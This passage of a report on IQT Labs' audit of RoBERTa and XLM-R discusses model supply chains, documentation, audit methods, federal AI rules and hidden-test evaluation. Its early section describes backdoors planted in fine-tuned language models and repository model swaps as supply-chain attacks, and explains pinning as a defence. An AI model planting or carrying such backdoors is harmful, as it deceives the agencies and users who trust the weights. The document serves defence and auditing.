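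A safer option is safetensors, a format from Hugging Face that stores the weights as plain data. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, paid for an outside review of the software that reads it. According to Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), two consultants spent a week examining and testing the code. The review also covered polyglots, files valid in two formats, which one program might read as harmless weights and another as something else. Two person-weeks is a modest effort for such widely used software, but few components of an AI system get even that much independent review.

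A safe file format does not protect against altered weights. An attacker could download RoBERTa, plant a backdoor as Beniwal and colleagues did, and upload the result as a valid safetensors file. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of tampering model poisoning and class it as a supply-chain attack, because the victim receives it inside a product they trust.

Users can't always tell whose model they are trusting. Anyone can open an account on Hugging Face under a name that resembles a well-known company's and upload a copy of its model. Even without impersonation, someone who needs a name-recognition model usually wants a fine-tuned version, which often comes from someone other than the original developer. The three models that Chadda and colleagues compared in their reusable test came from accounts called Davlan, dslim and Jean-Baptiste. Nothing suggests that these models are malicious,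 but Facebook's reputation is weak evidence that a model is safe once someone else has retrained and uploaded it.

The file can also change after a user has checked it. Code that loads a model often gives only the model's name, so the program downloads the newest version. RedDotRocket's *Silent Injection* warns that an attacker who gains control of the repository could use this to swap in a different model. Users can prevent this by pinning the download, which means specifying one exact version by its cryptographic fingerprint. RedDotRocket's developers have added a check for unpinned downloads to Bandit, a free scanner for insecure Python code.

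They describe pinned versions as immune to manipulation at the source, but pinning protects only against later changes. If someone had tampered with the model before the user chose a version, the pin would preserve the tampered copy. Pinning the surrounding software can also do harm if developers then forget about the pin. A project that fixed Jupyter Server at version 1.17.0 in May 2022 would still have the flaw that Ashley found.

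## Documentation, use cases and advice for government users

An agency with an unaltered copy of RoBERTa still has to decide whether the model is good enough for its work. After the audit, Brennen concluded that nobody can fully determine this by examining the model alone.

### Why the use matters

Brennen includes the consequences of an error, and what it takes to correct it, in a model's risk. Those depend on how someone uses the model, and RoBERTa has no fixed use. She told Fischer that judging the model's ethics was like trying to evaluate "the ethical implications of a hammer".

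Suppose, to take an invented case, that two models search the same documents for names:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Names missed | 10 | 2 |
| Other words wrongly marked as names | 2 | 20 |
| Total cost if a missed name is ten times as bad as a wrong mark | 102 | 40 |
| Total cost if a wrong mark is ten times as bad as a missed name | 30 | 202 |

Which model is safer depends on how it is used. A hospital that removes patients' names from records before publishing them should choose B, because each missed name exposes a patient. An analyst who has to investigate every name on the list by hand might prefer A.

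However, if B also marked fewer wrong words than A, it would be the better choice for both users, and an auditor could establish that without knowing anything about hospitals or analysts. An auditor can also report both error counts and let each user decide how much each kind of error matters.

### The case for auditing models anyway

In *Auditing Large Language Models* (2023), Mökander, Schuett and colleagues propose three kinds of audit and call the choice between auditing models and auditing applications a "false dichotomy". A governance audit examines how a developer works, including how its staff choose training data and who is responsible when something fails. A model audit tests the model after pretraining, before anyone adapts it. An application audit examines a finished product and continues while people use it. Each audit should inform the others, so that product auditors can use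 weaknesses found in a model to decide where to look.

Their main reason is that some faults are easier to fix at the source. They cite a study which found that commercial programs for identifying gender from photographs were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The companies quickly improved their programs after the results came out. A customer who audited only their own product might have found the same fault without being able to correct it.

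Mökander and colleagues accept that auditing a model without a use in mind is difficult, and they suggest two ways to do it. Auditors can examine properties of the model itself, such as gaps in its training data. They can also test it on many plausible uses and combine the results, weighting some more than others. But to choose the weights, someone still has to decide whether a missed name matters more than a wrong one.

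The Labs' results support model audits more than the hammer comparison suggests. The auditors needed the imaginary analyst in order to choose a task, but they could measure the low recall on Saisiyat names without knowing what the analyst would do with the list. That result spares others who plan to find names with XLM-R from having to discover the weakness themselves. Brennen acknowledged to Fischer that auditors can examine some aspects of a model in the abstract, but said they need to know its use to assess the whole risk. The Labs expected to audit only tools and complete systems from then on.

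Access to the developer is another difficulty. Mökander and colleagues want outside auditors to work with the developer, and a governance audit requires auditors to see internal documents and interview staff. The Labs could run any test on RoBERTa because it is free to download, but that didn't give them access to the people at Facebook who had chosen its training data.

Separate audits of the model and the product can still miss problems that arise between components. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical company chatbot for employees' mental health. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. The system adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the situation as a crisis. A language model then writes a reply based on a crisis plan, and a formal report about the employee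 is put on file. Testing the language model alone would not reveal the problem, and testing the whole chatbot might reveal it without showing which component caused it.

The audit's fill-in-the-blank test had the same problem on a small scale, because the negative scores could have come from either RoBERTa or the sentiment model. Neumann and Singh offer a conceptual argument with no experiments, so it is unclear how often such chains cause harm. Their suggestion to trace data from one component to the next is still sensible, because an agency that records each component's inputs and outputs can much more easily work out why a name disappeared.

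### What a user of RoBERTa would need to know

Most people who download a model will never audit it, so they depend on what others have written about it. Much of this appears in a model card, a short document that describes a model's training, intended uses and limits. Facebook's team did not write cards for RoBERTa or XLM-R, so Hugging Face's staff did. They warn on the RoBERTa card that the training text includes a lot of unfiltered material from the internet and that the model's predictions can be biased. The warning is accurate, but an analyst can't learn from it whether a name-finding tool will miss Arabic names.

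IQT Labs did not list documentation among its concerns when it announced the audit. The test results support better documentation because they show what a user would have needed to know.

A government user needs to know which languages the model learned from. XLM-R's developers list them in their paper, but the contrast between Amis and Saisiyat names suggests that the list is a poor guide to performance. The user also needs to know which tasks and languages someone has tested. The paper gives name-recognition scores for only four European languages, so an agency interested in Russian names would have had to run its own test or wait three years for the Labs' audit.

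The documentation should also describe known weaknesses in enough detail for a user to reproduce them. The recall for each language, the list of names and the scoring method are much more useful than a statement that the model "may perform less well on rare languages". Finally, users need to know where their file came from. For a fine-tuned copy, this means who made it, from which version of the original and with what data. The model card for the original XLM-R can't include these details for a copy that a stranger uploaded later.

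Poor documentation is a wider problem on Hugging Face. *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* (Stalnaker, 2025) examined 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets and reported examples of shortcomings. Stricter rules for model cards would help, but developers can only document what they know. Brennen thinks many of the developers of FakeFinder's detection models did not know that their training data contained only face swaps.

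### Five lessons for an agency

Brennen's practical advice comes from three audits between June 2021 and January 2023. They covered FakeFinder, RoBERTa and SkyScan, a tool that collects and labels aircraft images. She wrote the five lessons for auditors of any AI tool, not as recommendations to the government about RoBERTa, but an agency that wants to adopt an open model can still apply them.

To follow her advice to avoid "Model Groupthink", the agency would have to include people other than data scientists. In the SkyScan audit, two team members were able to design attacks that faked GPS signals only because one of them knew hardware well. For a name-finding tool, a linguist might be just as valuable. One who knew Saisiyat could have told the Labs whether the vertical bar in ":|'" belongs in the language's spelling.

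Brennen tells auditors to examine the use case as well as the model. An agency has an advantage over the Labs here because it knows what it wants the tool to do. Before any testing, its staff should write down which languages matter, what happens to a name after the model finds it, and how many missed names would be too many. They should then test the model on their own documents, because results from *The Great Gatsby* may not apply to intercepted emails or scanned shipping records.

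The third lesson is to check for bias as well as accuracy. FakeFinder's detection models had done best in a contest with more than 35,000 entries, yet one of them was badly biased. BNH.AI's tests for FakeFinder compared rates between groups and checked whether the differences were statistically significant. An agency should do both when testing how a model handles different groups of names.

Brennen argues that attackers usually take the easiest way in, and that where an agency hosts a model and how its staff access it are often more pressing security concerns than the model itself. She gives the Jupyter flaws as an example. An agency would need a list of all the software used with the model, including version numbers, and someone responsible for installing patches.

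Users may not know what a tool can't do. Brennen would rather warn them in the interface than in the documentation, because busy people don't go looking for a tool's limitations. For the imagined analyst, the interface could show, above the list of names, which languages the agency has tested and what share of names the tool missed in each.

These lessons are sensible, but they rest on the auditors' own experience. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) criticize most methods for evaluating AI for lacking evidence that they are usable or effective. Their method combines interviews with everyone involved in a system and a rubric for judging how people built it and what it does. They tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing-assistance tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts. They found problems specific to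 each tool, but describe their evidence as early.

Kim and colleagues distinguish an audit, which mostly covers results after release, from assurance, which covers the whole life of a system and how people run it. IQT Labs called its work an "assurance audit", but by this definition it was an audit. An agency building its own tool can go further, because it can interview the developers and analysts and fix problems before anyone relies on the results.

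### Federal rules and Chinese models

In April 2025 the White House (2025) announced two memos, one on how federal agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. The first is consistent with Brennen's argument, since its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" uses, such as biometric identification, whichever model an agency chooses. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, agencies had until April 2026 to make these systems comply or shut them down, and they must publicly disclose any waivers. According to the OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026), the memo on buying requires contracts to protect privacy and stop vendors from training public models on non-public government data, and it requires agencies to involve legal, privacy and IT staff. These contract terms don't apply when an employee downloads RoBERTa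 for free, because there is no contract with a seller. Neither memo covers national security systems, so the Labs' imagined analyst may fall outside both.

Congress has lately been more concerned with where models come from. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China warned that companies can download a Chinese model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on in other products without disclosing its origin. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees' 12 recommendations include a standard for sourcing models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work. The committees also want an AI "bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product. This would help users of any model, including the many fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa. The ban addresses a narrower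 danger, that a developer who answers to the Chinese government might build in behaviour that ordinary tests miss. The worry is reasonable, but an American model can also contain a planted backdoor, and users can't tell from a model's origin how well it finds Russian names.

### From one audit to a repeatable test

The Labs turned some of their tests into a free program called Daisy Bell. Calix and Ben-Joseph named it after the first song a computer sang, which the computer HAL also sings in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A user types a one-line command naming a model on Hugging Face, and the program works out what the model does and runs bias tests on it. It can test models that recognize names, fill in blanks or sort text into categories, and the Labs later extended it to some chatbots.

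Daisy Bell is convenient, but it makes it easy to test a model without thinking about how the model will be used. Its results are better treated as leads than as final conclusions. On the download page for IQT Labs' *daisybell*, the developers label version 0.4.4 "alpha", meaning an early, unfinished release, and list documentation as unfinished work. They uploaded that version with a tool released in 2024, so development continued for at least a year after the audit.

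An audit took the Labs several months and covered a single system, while developers were constantly releasing new models. Chadda and colleagues therefore proposed a more ambitious plan, an "Evaluation Authority", which would be a trusted organisation that maintains a set of tests and runs them on any model that someone submits. In *A Practitioner's Perspective*, Chadda (2023) compares it to *Consumer Reports*, the American magazine that tests household products. With colleagues at UL, a product-safety organisation, the Labs built a working version and released the software, Dyff, as open source.

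A developer submits a model, and the software runs it on a hidden set of names from different languages. The developer gets back a report with overall results but never sees the names. In the demonstration, IQT Labs compared three name-recognition models and recommended none of them because the best choice would depend on the use. IQT Labs also tested six sizes of an image-recognition model on blurred pictures to show that the software could handle other tasks.

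Chadda and colleagues hide the data because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. If the names were public, a developer could train a model on them, which would raise its score without necessarily making it better at finding other names from the same languages. Without access to the names, developers can raise the score most easily by improving the model.

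Secrecy has drawbacks, which Chadda and colleagues partly acknowledge. A developer who learns that recall is low for one language, but not which names the model missed, will find it harder to work out why. Outsiders also can't check the test for mistakes. People can question the vertical bar in the Saisiyat suffix only because Calix and Ben-Joseph published the characters. In a hidden dataset, a stray character could lower every model's score for years. An Evaluation Authority could reduce this risk by letting independent linguists inspect the names, or by publishing each test set after replacing it.

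The plan also sets no pass mark, although Chadda and colleagues want models to have to pass the tests before release. They hope instead that developers will compete for better scores. Competition might improve models over time, but an agency can't judge from competition alone whether the best available model is good enough to use.

It is unclear whether anyone still maintains Daisy Bell or Dyff, but the idea doesn't depend on either program. An agency could keep its own set of names, hidden from the models' developers and drawn from the languages and documents it works with, and run every candidate model on it. Its staff could check the names for errors and add a new test whenever the tool missed a name that mattered.
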